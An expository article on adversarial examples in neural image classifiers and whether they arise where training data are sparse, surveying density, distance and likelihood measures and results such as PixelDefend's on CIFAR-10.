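# Using the training data distribution to find where neural classifiers are vulnerable

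## What does it mean for a classifier to have weak regions?

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. To build one, a developer gathers examples with their correct labels, and a training procedure adjusts the program's weights (internal numbers, often many millions of them) until its answers mostly agree with the labels. Such a classifier can classify more than 90% of new images correctly and still misclassify one of those images after someone alters it too slightly for a person to notice.

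Every possible input can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each number in the input. A weak region is a part of that space where the classifier errs, or where a small change to the input makes it err. A long-standing idea is that weak regions lie where training examples were sparse. If that is right, a developer could use the training data to find them before an attacker does. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) lists vision for autonomous cars, face recognition and malware detection as applications where such failures become a security problem.

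### What a classifier learns from its examples

CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs on which much of this research runs, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, among them cats, trucks and frogs. Each image is 32 pixels by 32, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers. To train a classifier, the developer picks a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The real aim, in the notation of Mądry and colleagues, is a low expected loss over the training distribution D, the probability distribution from which the examples came:

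E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ L(θ, x, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and θ denotes the weights. Nobody knows D, so the developer cannot compute this quantity and instead lowers the average loss over the training set, which is a finite sample from D.

The training loss is an average over examples, so each part of the input space counts in proportion to the number of examples it holds. In a region with no examples, a wrong answer adds nothing to the loss, and the classifier's behaviour depends only on its design and what it learned elsewhere. This is much of the reason to look for weak regions using the training data. But a lack of examples is little evidence by itself that a region is weak, because a classifier that generalises at all gives sensible answers at points where it had no example, and nearly every test image is such a point.

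### One attack, in numbers

An image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most 8 steps, or 8/255 on the rescaled axis. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. Researchers usually measure the perturbation with the maximum norm (L∞), which is the size of the largest change to any single value. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values in the image can change at once. Each value has up to 17 whole-number options, so one photograph has up to 17³⁰⁷² altered versions, a number with about 3,780 digits.

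*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the standard definition of an adversarial example. Given an input x that the classifier labels correctly, an attack searches for an alteration δ, within a size limit ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that makes the classifier's top answer for x + δ wrong. If the search succeeds, x + δ is an adversarial example. Common attacks compute how the loss changes with each input value, move every value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, trim the total change back to the limit, and repeat.

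Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack. Strictly, it should count the inputs for which no successful δ exists, but no one can search the whole budget, so in practice it counts the inputs on which every attack tried has failed. As Salvatore and colleagues note, the measured figure is therefore an upper bound, and a better attack can only lower it. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) defines the attack success rate as the fraction of successful attacks on correctly classified test images, which excludes images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack.

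Salvatore and colleagues report that one ordinary network has 94.78% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images but 0% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255.

The main remedy is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues wrote as a contest between two optimisations:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

At each step of adversarial training, an attack on the current network finds the image alterations that raise the loss most (the inner maximum). The training procedure then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images (the outer minimum). In 2017, a network trained this way reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attack it was tested on.

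Networks have become more robust since then, but training them has taken large amounts of data and computation. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, some of which use the network's internals and some only its outputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) put the leaderboard's best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 75.28% in July 2026, and the average over its 98 robust models at 53.44%. The best network classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly. Out of 10,000 test images, it therefore gets 9,360 right before the attack and 7,528 after it, so the attack succeeds on about 19.6% of the images it had classified correctly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with provable limits on their sensitivity, reports that a model with 74% robust accuracy needed 300 million artificially generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations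 to train.

Classifiers that use random numbers while they classify have scored slightly higher. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, reached 76.63% in September, and Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, reached 76.11% in November. These classifiers were tested with a version of AutoAttack that averages over the randomness. Habibi and colleagues use the leaderboard's numbers only as context because the test procedures differ. After more than a decade of work, the best classifiers still fail on roughly a quarter of small photographs under alterations of 8 steps in 255.

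### What "the data" can mean

Four different things go by the name of "the data" in this field, and arguments about weak regions often slide from one to another.

The training set is the 50,000 images. The training distribution is the process that produced them, including the particular cameras, websites and human labellers, and it could have produced a different 50,000. Density at a point is the probability this distribution puts in a small region around the point, divided by the region's volume. A gap in the training set may be an accident of sampling that more data from the same source would fill, but more data would not fill a gap in the distribution itself.

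Most of the space is empty in this second sense. An image made by setting the 3,072 numbers at random looks like television static. Natural images seem to lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images in a CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 20 independent ways. Stutz and colleagues give a simple example of an image off this surface. In EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, certain background pixels always have the same value, so changing one of them even slightly produces an image with zero probability.

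Being off the manifold is different from being rare. A photograph of a truck from underneath is unusual, but a camera could take it, so it lies on the manifold, in a region with little data. An ordinary photograph of a truck with faint computed noise added can be off the manifold and still be very close to thousands of training images.

The inputs a classifier receives in use may come from a different distribution from the training data, for example because the camera is new or the weather is foggy. An attacker's inputs don't come from any fixed distribution, because the attacker chooses each one for its effect on the classifier.

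### Three claims that need separate tests

With these terms in hand, the idea that weak regions lie where data are sparse turns out to be at least three ideas:

- (a) Adversarial examples themselves lie where density is low.
- (b) Starting inputs far from the training data are easier to attack.
- (c) Groups with few training examples are less robust.

Claim (a) is about the altered point x + δ, claim (b) is about the point x where the attack starts, and claim (c) is about whole classes or subgroups. Evidence for one of these claims usually doesn't support the others, though it is easy to misread it that way.

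Suppose every image, typical or odd, is a short step from empty space, where the classifier fails. Then (a) is true and (b) is false, because the position of the starting input doesn't matter. The ordinary network's 0% robust accuracy makes (b) hard to test. At ε = 8/255 the attack succeeds from every starting input, so the success rate cannot distinguish well-covered inputs from poorly covered ones. Testing (b) requires a smaller ε, a more robust network, or a measure of the smallest change that causes an error on each image.

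Conversely, an unusual truck image may lie close to the boundary with cars, and the change that makes the classifier label it a car may move it towards the dense middle of the car images. That would fit (b) and count against (a).

Claim (c) also involves a group's density, which is different from the number of examples in it. Two hundred nearly identical photographs of one red truck form a small group but a dense one, while five thousand photographs of every kind of bird may be spread thinly. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each class, so class size can't explain any difference in robustness between its cats and its trucks.

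### Where the idea came from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced adversarial examples for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong class, and found one that was hard to see for every network and every sample they studied. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hard for a person to read, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

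They acknowledged that their explanation was a guess. Adversarial inputs may be "of extremely low probability", so that a test set rarely or never contains one, and yet lie close to virtually every test case, just as there is a fraction arbitrarily close to any number. They also described these inputs as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would seldom hit.

This is weaker than claim (a), though later writers have often read it as claim (a). *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) makes the analogy exact with a toy classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative, and is right about every irrational number and wrong about every fraction. It has zero probability of error on a number picked at random, yet every number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. If the test numbers follow a bell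 curve, the fractions have a total probability of zero, but many of them lie near the peak, where density is highest. So a set of errors can be very rare in total without lying where data are sparse. Any accurate classifier has errors of low total probability, by definition. And if there is a pocket near virtually every test case, the original guess counts against claim (b).

A second experiment by Szegedy and colleagues tested whether the weakness depends on the particular training set. They split 60,000 digit images into two halves, trained networks of the same design on each, and altered test images to fool the first network. The second network misclassified only 5.9% of these altered images, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. With the alterations enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1, it misclassified 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. The two networks shared no training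 images, so some of the weakness must come from the distribution, task and training method they had in common, rather than from gaps in one particular sample.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) compared classifiers to a "Potemkin village", a convincing false front, because they work on natural inputs but fail at points that don't have high probability under the data distribution. In one test, they fed 10,000 images of pure random noise to a network trained on digits. It assigned more than 50% probability to some digit for 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those cases. This is good evidence of misplaced confidence far from the data, but it doesn't show how the network responds to small alterations of real digits, because pure noise is far from any real digit.

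For small alterations the same paper has a rival explanation, in which density plays no part. Take a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Change every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n input values and weights of average size m, the total moves by

ε · m · n

For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, this is about 96 times m, although no single value has moved by more than 0.032. The many tiny changes add up because they all push the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same problem. Their linear account suggests attacking a network with a single step along the sign of the gradient. At ε = 0.25, this made one digit classifier err on 89.4% of test images, and training on such images cut that to 17.9%. They rejected the pocket explanation because they found that wrong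 answers fill broad, continuous stretches along the right direction. They concluded that the direction of the change matters more than the particular point in space. If so, knowing where the training data lie would be of limited help.

Tanay and Griffin argued that high dimension and linearity together are not enough to produce adversarial examples. Small changes to every pixel add up to a larger change in a linear classifier's weighted sum as the number of pixels grows, but the sum itself grows in proportion. When they enlarged digit images from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, a linear classifier still needed about the same change per pixel to fail. They also built two classes of image with random noise on the left half and a right half that was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier separates these perfectly and has no adversarial examples, because an image reaches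 the border between classes only when its right half is visibly greyed. They proposed instead that adversarial examples arise when the border lies close alongside the data manifold, where it can tilt in directions in which the data barely vary without reducing accuracy.

In 2018, Stutz and colleagues described the view that adversarial examples leave the data manifold as widely accepted, but noted that only one earlier study had supported it experimentally. The question is still open. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists both off-manifold inputs and local linearity as explanations, and Salvatore and colleagues write that researchers don't agree on the cause.

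### What a developer could do with each claim

Developers can use adversarial training to strengthen a network without knowing where it is weak, but *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) reports that it takes around nine times the computation of ordinary training. A method that found the weak regions with little computation would let developers focus both adversarial training and testing on them.

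Claim (c) would be the easiest to use, since it requires only counting the examples in each group and deciding to collect more from the scarce groups. Claim (b) would let a developer rank inputs by their distance from the training data and attack the most distant first. Claim (a), which has the longest history, helps least before deployment because it concerns the altered input, whose density can't be measured until someone has made that input. It could support an alarm on a running system if the density measure can detect alterations as small as 8 steps in 255.

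## How is an input's distance from the training data measured?

Testing claims (a) and (b) requires a measure of how well the training data cover an input. Researchers use several, including the average distance to a few similar training images and the probability that a trained model assigns to the whole image. These measures often give conflicting results, and the choice of coordinates can matter more than the choice of formula.

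### Distance to the nearest examples

The simplest score is the average distance from an input to its k nearest training examples. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, define it as

D(x) = (1/k) · Σ ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖

where the sum runs over the k nearest examples xᵢ. The function h gives the embedding of an image, which is the list of numbers by which a network represents the image at one of its inner layers.

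Suppose the training points are (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (4,4), k = 2, and distances are measured without an embedding. The input (0.5, 0.5) is √0.5 from each of the three points near the origin, so its score is about 0.71. The input (3,3) is √2 ≈ 1.41 from (4,4) and √13 ≈ 3.61 from the next nearest point, so its score is their mean, about 2.51. With k = 1, the score of (3,3) would fall to 1.41, so a single isolated example, perhaps a mislabelled one, would make the area around it look covered.

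Zhang and colleagues used k = 5 and found much the same pattern with 10, 100 and 1,000. The choice of k sometimes matters more. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) measured only the distance to the k-th neighbour. They tried ten values of k between 1 and 5,000, chose 50, and warned that the best value may differ between datasets and that finding it requires extra data.

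The method needs no training beyond that of the network that supplies the embedding, but it must store the embedding of every training example. For CIFAR-10 and an embedding of 768 numbers, that means storing 38.4 million numbers and comparing each new input with all 50,000 stored embeddings.

The score is related to the density of the training data but doesn't equal it. If the k-th neighbour is at distance r in a space of d dimensions, the density nearby is roughly proportional to k/(n·rᵈ), where n is the number of training examples. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that a CIFAR-10 class varies along about 20 dimensions. With d = 20, a distance 10% larger means a density almost seven times lower.

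### Which coordinates?

Which of two inputs is farther from the training data can depend on how the coordinates are scaled. Suppose the only training point is (0,0). The input (2,0) is at distance 2 and the input (0,1) is at distance 1, so (2,0) is farther. Dividing the first coordinate by four, as if converting it to a larger unit, moves (2,0) to (0.5,0). Its distance is then 0.5, so (0,1) is farther.

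Pixel values are poor coordinates for measuring the distance between images. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image of a truck by 30/255 moves it 3.75 times as far as the largest attack allowed by a budget of 8/255, although a viewer still sees the same truck. Ding and colleagues note that images in pixel space cluster by colour, brightness and texture, and that two pictures of the same object can be far apart if the object is shifted sideways in one of them.

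Researchers therefore prefer to measure distance in an embedding, where a well-trained network places images of similar things close together. But if the embedding comes from the classifier being tested, the distance depends on the same network whose vulnerabilities it is meant to explain. The classifier may discard features that don't help separate its classes, so two images that differ only in those features can have almost the same embedding. An unusual image that it mistakes for a typical cat will be embedded near the cats and appear well covered by the training data. In the last layers, an image far from its class may also just be close to the boundary with another class, in which case a correlation between distance and successful attacks is weak evidence about the role of the training data.

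Zhang and colleagues found similar trends with embeddings from an ordinary network and from an adversarially trained one. This is somewhat reassuring, but both networks had learned from the same labelled images. The researchers also found that slightly darkened digits had almost the same distance scores as the originals, even though their network was far easier to fool on the darkened ones. Using a separate network trained on other data would avoid the circularity, but it would measure differences that may not matter to the classifier.

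### Distance to class means

The Mahalanobis distance takes its units from the data. It uses the mean embedding μ of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the embeddings spread in each direction and how the directions vary together. The score is the distance to the nearest class mean, in these units:

M(x) = min over classes of √[ (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ) ]

Suppose a class has its mean at (0,0) and variances of 16 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Then (2,0) is at distance √(4/16) = 0.5 from the mean, and (0,1) is at distance 1. Stretching or rotating the axes changes the covariance matrix Σ to match and leaves these distances the same, so a change of units can no longer change which point is farther from the mean.

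The score needs class labels, but it stores only one mean per class and one matrix, however many training images there are. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses a version for comparison that fits a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) to each class in the network's last layer. This assumes that each class forms one rounded cloud. If the trucks form two clusters, one of front views and one of side views, the empty point midway between them gets a perfect score.

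### Kernel density estimation

Kernel density estimation gives an actual density. It places a small bump K, usually a Gaussian, on every training example and averages their heights at x:

p̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ K(x − xᵢ; H)

The bandwidth H sets how wide the bumps are. For the four training points above and bumps with a standard deviation of 1, the density is about 0.093 at (0.5, 0.5) and 0.015 at (3, 3), a ratio of about six. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the ratio is about sixty. The density is higher at (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the chosen bandwidth. Computing the density takes a similar amount of computation to the nearest-neighbour score, because every training example contributes.

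The method fails in high-dimensional spaces. A box that covers a tenth of each axis holds 1% of a square but only 10⁻⁷⁶⁸ of a space with 768 dimensions. To hold a tenth of that space, a box must cover 99.7% of every axis. Narrow bumps therefore miss almost every new input, while wide ones smooth away the differences between regions.

Distances between high-dimensional inputs also tend to be similar. If two images each consisted of 3,072 independent random values between 0 and 1, the distance between them would average about 22.6 with a standard deviation of only 0.24, so the nearest image would be almost as far away as the farthest. Distances between real images vary more because their pixels are correlated. Even so, Zhang and colleagues found that kernel density estimation worked poorly on embeddings, which still have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. They used it only after reducing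 the embeddings with t-SNE, a method for drawing low-dimensional maps of data, and they regarded the resulting figures as rough.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of examples around a point grows with distance from it. Doubling the radius of a small circle around the point doubles the number of examples inside it if they lie along a line, and quadruples the number if they lie on a flat sheet. When the number grows as the radius to the power m, the LID is m.

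Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025), in *GradID*, describe two ways to estimate it: from the ratio of the distances to the two nearest neighbours, or from the logarithms of such ratios over k neighbours, for which they use k = 10. A common form of the latter is

LID(x) = − [ (1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹

where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest example. Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3 give an LID of about 2. Neighbours at 10, 10.1 and 10.2 give about 101. An input well away from all the data has neighbours at nearly equal distances, which is why a high LID often goes with isolation, and why researchers have tried it on adversarial examples.

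But the estimate uses only ratios of distances, so multiplying every distance by ten leaves it unchanged, and it can't show how far away the data are. It also assumes that the neighbours are close enough to reveal the local shape, which is false for inputs that have no close neighbours. In the four-point example, the two nearest neighbours of (0.5, 0.5) are equally far away, so both logarithms are zero and the estimate is infinite.

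### Likelihood, and its rank

A generative model learns to produce new images like those it was trained on, and some kinds can also compute the likelihood of a given image. PixelCNN, for example, predicts each colour value from the ones before it and multiplies the results:

p(x) = Π p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The product is too small to read comfortably, so researchers report bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. A lower value means a higher likelihood.

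Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, turned the likelihood into a p-value. They counted the training images, T out of N, whose likelihood is no higher than the input's, and computed

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

If 499 of 50,000 training images have a likelihood no higher than the input's, the p-value is 500/50,001, or about 0.01. P-values for inputs from the training distribution should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 1% of those inputs would have a p-value that low.

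This holds only if the generative model assigns similar likelihoods to new images and to its training images. A model that has partly memorised its training set gives those images higher likelihoods, which makes ordinary new images look rarer than they are. Song and colleagues checked this and found that the p-values of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images were almost evenly spread. Ranking the input against images kept out of training would avoid the problem.

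Most of the work is in training the generative model, but the resulting score doesn't depend on the classifier. The p-value isn't the probability that an input is adversarial. The test also detects only unusually low likelihoods, so an input with a higher likelihood than every training image gets a p-value of 1.

### House numbers that look more likely than the training data

Such inputs are common. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10. Glow is a normalizing flow, a network that turns images into random noise with an invertible function and so can compute their density exactly. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, where a lower value means a higher density. Images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that the model had never seen, averaged 2.389. Over 3,072 dimensions the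 gap is about 3,300 bits, which means the model gave the house numbers a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times higher.

The whole set of house numbers was shifted towards higher likelihood, not just a few unusual images. PixelCNN and variational autoencoders behaved the same way, as did models trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits, or trained on faces and tested on house numbers. But a model trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 images the higher likelihood.

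Yet images sampled from the CIFAR-10 model don't show house numbers. This is partly because a region with high density can be so small that it holds almost no probability. For a Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, density is highest at the centre, about 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher than at a sample's typical distance from it, √3072 ≈ 55 standard deviations. Samples still practically never land near the centre, because the region around it has so little volume.

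Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain how a model can give simple images a high density but little total probability. Their toy model puts almost all the probability on a thin sheet and a tiny share on a thin thread. Suppose the sheet is one unit long and wide, the thread is one unit long, both are 0.0001 thick, and the thread holds one thousandth of the probability. The thread is then about ten times as dense as the sheet, but only one sample in a thousand comes from it. Similarly, images of house numbers vary in fewer ways than photographs of animals and vehicles, so a model can give them a high density with very little total probability. To explain why models do this, Kamkari and colleagues point to earlier findings that flows respond mainly to local relations between neighbouring pixels, which simple images share.

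### Why a perfect density model would not settle it

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) proved in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that the difficulty would remain even if the model gave the true density of the data at every point.

Let f be a smooth, invertible change of coordinates, so that each input x gets the new description z = f(x) and no information is lost. A tiny region around x with volume v holds probability p(x)·v. In the new coordinates the same region has volume |det J(x)|·v, where J is the matrix of derivatives of f, and it must still hold the same probability. Dividing the probability by the new volume gives the change-of-variables formula:

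p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|

Density falls where f stretches the space and rises where f compresses it. Suppose point A has density 3 and point B has density 1. If f stretches the space around A sixfold and leaves the space around B unchanged, the new densities are 0.5 and 1, so A is now less dense than B.

Dividing one axis by four reversed the order of two distances above, but it can't reorder densities because it multiplies them all by four. Densities change order only if the stretching varies from place to place.

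With such stretching, any order is possible. Choose any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number. Keep every coordinate except the last, and replace the last one, x_D, with

z_D = ∫ from 0 to x_D of p(x₁, …, x_D₋₁, t) / s(x₁, …, x_D₋₁, t) dt

The determinant of J is now p(x)/s(x), so the formula gives a new density of s(x). Any ranking of inputs can therefore be obtained by ranking them by density in some set of coordinates. If s is 1 everywhere, all inputs have the same density. Le Lan and Dinh also proved that, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

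Ordinary image processing can also have large effects, so the problem is not limited to contrived coordinates. Replacing each colour value v with √v, a simple brightness correction, stretches the scale at v by a factor of 1/(2√v). The density of an image with every value at 0.1 therefore falls by a factor of 3 per value relative to that of an image with every value at 0.9. Over 3,072 values this is a factor of about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, which is larger than the average gap between CIFAR-10 and the house numbers.

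In Le Lan and Dinh's example with single pixels, nearly all the pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A viewer picks out the white pixels as odd. But the black pixels occupy a thousand times as much colour space as the white ones, so black and white have the same density. A perfect density model therefore flags only the dark grey pixels.

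The theorem applies to continuous densities, whereas an image file holds whole numbers, and relabelling a file does not change its probability. Le Lan and Dinh reply that choosing which inputs to count as distinct is similarly arbitrary. They also assume that the density is above zero everywhere, but some researchers assume that house numbers have zero probability under the CIFAR-10 distribution. A perfect model would then give them zero density in any coordinates, and Glow's result would be estimation error. Le Lan and Dinh answer that the slightest random noise in either dataset makes the two overlap. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows the true distribution.

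### Typical likelihoods and likelihood ratios

One response is to check whether an input's likelihood is normal for the training data, rather than whether it is high. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, take a batch of M inputs and accept it if

| −(1/M) · Σ log p(xₘ) − H | ≤ ε

Here H is the average of −log p over the training set, and ε is a tolerance (not the perturbation budget) set using held-out images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images, all batches of ten, and about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches.

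An attacker may send only one image, though, and the test can't distinguish inputs whose likelihoods coincide. For example, under a Glow model trained on faces, the likelihoods of faces and of CIFAR-10 images peak at nearly the same value. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports sizeable gains from applying the test to single images with a newer kind of model. Le Lan and Dinh's argument still applies, because every input is typical in coordinates where the density is uniform.

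Ren and colleagues compare two models instead. One learns from the training images, the other from copies in which, typically, 10% to 20% of the values have been replaced at random, so that it learns the background but not the objects. The score is

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

If both models capture the background equally well, its contribution cancels out of the ratio. Ren and colleagues report the result as an AUROC, the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random foreign one. Guessing gives 0.5. For a model trained on images of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, the AUROC rose from 0.091 with plain likelihood to 0.996 with the ratio.

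The ratio also doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same |det J(x)|, which cancels. But someone has to choose the background distribution, which Le Lan and Dinh describe as a guess about how anomalies are distributed. Using plain density amounts to guessing that anomalies are spread evenly in the current coordinates. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) objects to the extra model and its two settings. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) still considers the problem only partly solved, because the user must find out what the background statistics are. The guess is especially hard to make for adversarial examples, because an attacker's inputs follow no fixed distribution.

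Kamkari and colleagues count an input as familiar only if its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension (LID) are both high. They estimate the LID from the generative model because an unfamiliar input has no training examples close enough to estimate it from.

### Newer models, and likelihood in an embedding

Better generative models have not removed the reversal in pixel space. Ding and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in small steps, on CIFAR-10, and it also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports the same reversal, which was strongest when the training images were more complex than the foreign ones. *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) uses scores built from a recent model's densities to rank images in ImageNet,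 a large collection of photographs sorted into classes. The top-ranked images of hammerhead sharks had fairly simple compositions at some settings of the score and more complex scenes at others.

The reversal seems to come more from image data than from likelihood itself. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested a normalizing flow on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns. Its average AUROC was 0.858, the best of the 14 methods they compared. They attribute this to the data's lower dimension and the weaker correlations between columns. They count a reversal only when most of the other methods do clearly better, so a dataset on which every method does poorly does not count.

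The flow also did well on embeddings of images. Ding and colleagues got a similar result on a larger scale with a diffusion model, which they fitted to embeddings of ImageNet images and tested on four image collections from outside ImageNet. Fitting took about 12 minutes on one graphics card, and the model scored 1,500 embeddings a second. The table gives the average AUROC, in percent, for the five networks that supplied the embeddings.

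| Network | Trained with labels? | Distance to k-th neighbour | Mahalanobis | Diffusion likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | No | 66.6 | – | 63.8 |
| DINO | No | 87.3 | – | 87.2 |
| DINOv2 | No | 93.1 | – | 93.2 |
| ResNet-50d | Yes | 89.7 | 88.3 | 83.2 |
| ViT | Yes | 92.5 | 96.0 | 95.2 |

Among the three networks trained without labels, changing the network moves the result by up to 29 points, while changing the score moves it by less than 3. No score is best for every network. The likelihood does well with ViT but badly with ResNet-50d, where the distance to the k-th neighbour does better by more than 6 points. Le Lan and Dinh's argument would lead one to expect this dependence on the network, because a good embedding supplies the prior knowledge about which differences matter, and the density estimate depends on it. The two networks trained with labels were also trained on a much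 larger collection than the ImageNet images treated as familiar here, so their embeddings reflect more than that training data.

Other recent methods use signals other than the likelihood. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the ratio between the slope and curvature of the log-density around an embedding, which stays fairly constant for familiar inputs. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) tests whether the noise that a generative model associates with an input has the expected statistics. Le Lan and Dinh's exchange result implies that the right overall distribution of noise does not determine which individual inputs are ordinary.

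Nearly all of these benchmarks test whether a score can distinguish one collection of images from another, such as animals from house numbers. A score can do well on them and still fail to respond to pixel changes of 8/255, as claim (a) requires, or to rank images within a single collection, as claim (b) requires.

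## Do adversarial examples lie where training data are scarce?

Claim (a) is that adversarial examples lie where density is low. To test this, researchers have to compare the density of an altered image with that of its original, when the pixel values of the two differ by only a few steps out of 255. They also have to determine whether the difference in density is related to the classifier's mistake. Researchers have good evidence that attacks lower density, but nearly all other small changes lower it too, including harmless ones.

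### Likelihood before and after an attack

In 2017 Song and colleagues trained a PixelCNN, a generative model that computes likelihoods, on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. They then altered test images to fool a separate classifier, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a 255-step scale. The classifier was a ResNet, a common type of image network, with 92% accuracy. The PixelCNN was trained without any information about the classifier or the attacks, but it gave the altered images systematically lower likelihoods than the originals.

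They used four attacks, with random noise for comparison. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, and the basic iterative method (BIM) repeats it in smaller steps. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear near the image and moves the image toward the closest decision boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The table gives the classifier's accuracy and the distribution of the p-values, which should be evenly spread for ordinary images.

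| Alteration, up to 8/255 | Classifier's accuracy | P-values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | Almost evenly spread |
| Random noise | 87% | Far too low |
| FGSM | 15% | Far too low |
| BIM | 0% | Far too low |
| DeepFool | 6% | Too low, by less |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0% | Too low, by less |

Song and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples lie mainly in low-probability regions of the training distribution, and that they fool classifiers because the training set has too few examples there. This would also explain why an image made to fool one network often fools another, since networks trained on the same images have few training examples in the same regions.

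The table supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner fooled the classifier more often than FGSM but lowered the p-values less, because they make smaller changes. The p-values track the size of a change more closely than its effect on the classifier.

Random noise is the clearest example of this. The researchers set a cut-off of 4.5 bits per dimension, where a higher value means a less likely image. Only 175 of the 10,000 unaltered test images were above it. After random noise of up to 8 steps was added, 9,874 were above it, but the classifier still labelled 87.3% of the noisy images correctly.

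Noise of this kind lowers the likelihood under any density model. Each colour value shifts by one of 17 equally likely amounts, and encoding that shift takes log₂ 17 ≈ 4.1 bits per value (slightly less near the ends of the colour scale), however good the model is. Unaltered test images averaged only 3.0 bits per value. The drop in likelihood therefore comes from the noise and doesn't depend on the classifier.

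Song and colleagues answered that a classifier could fail on noise. They described one that gives the ResNet's answer for images below the cut-off and a random label for all others, and estimated that it would classify about 90.6% of unaltered images correctly but only 11.0% of noisy ones. Good accuracy on clean images therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to noise, and they attributed ordinary networks' resistance to a bias in how those networks generalise. This supports a weaker version of claim (a), that low density leaves the classifier's behaviour undetermined, but it doesn't explain why a real network fails on one improbable image and succeeds on another.

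### How far adversarial examples are from the manifold

A PixelCNN can assign higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, so a test that doesn't rely on likelihoods is useful. Stutz and colleagues measured how far adversarial examples lie from the data manifold. They built the FONTS dataset with a program that draws the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, then shifts, shears, scales and rotates them. Six numbers determine the transformation, so the images of one letter in one typeface form a six-dimensional surface in a space of 784 pixel values.

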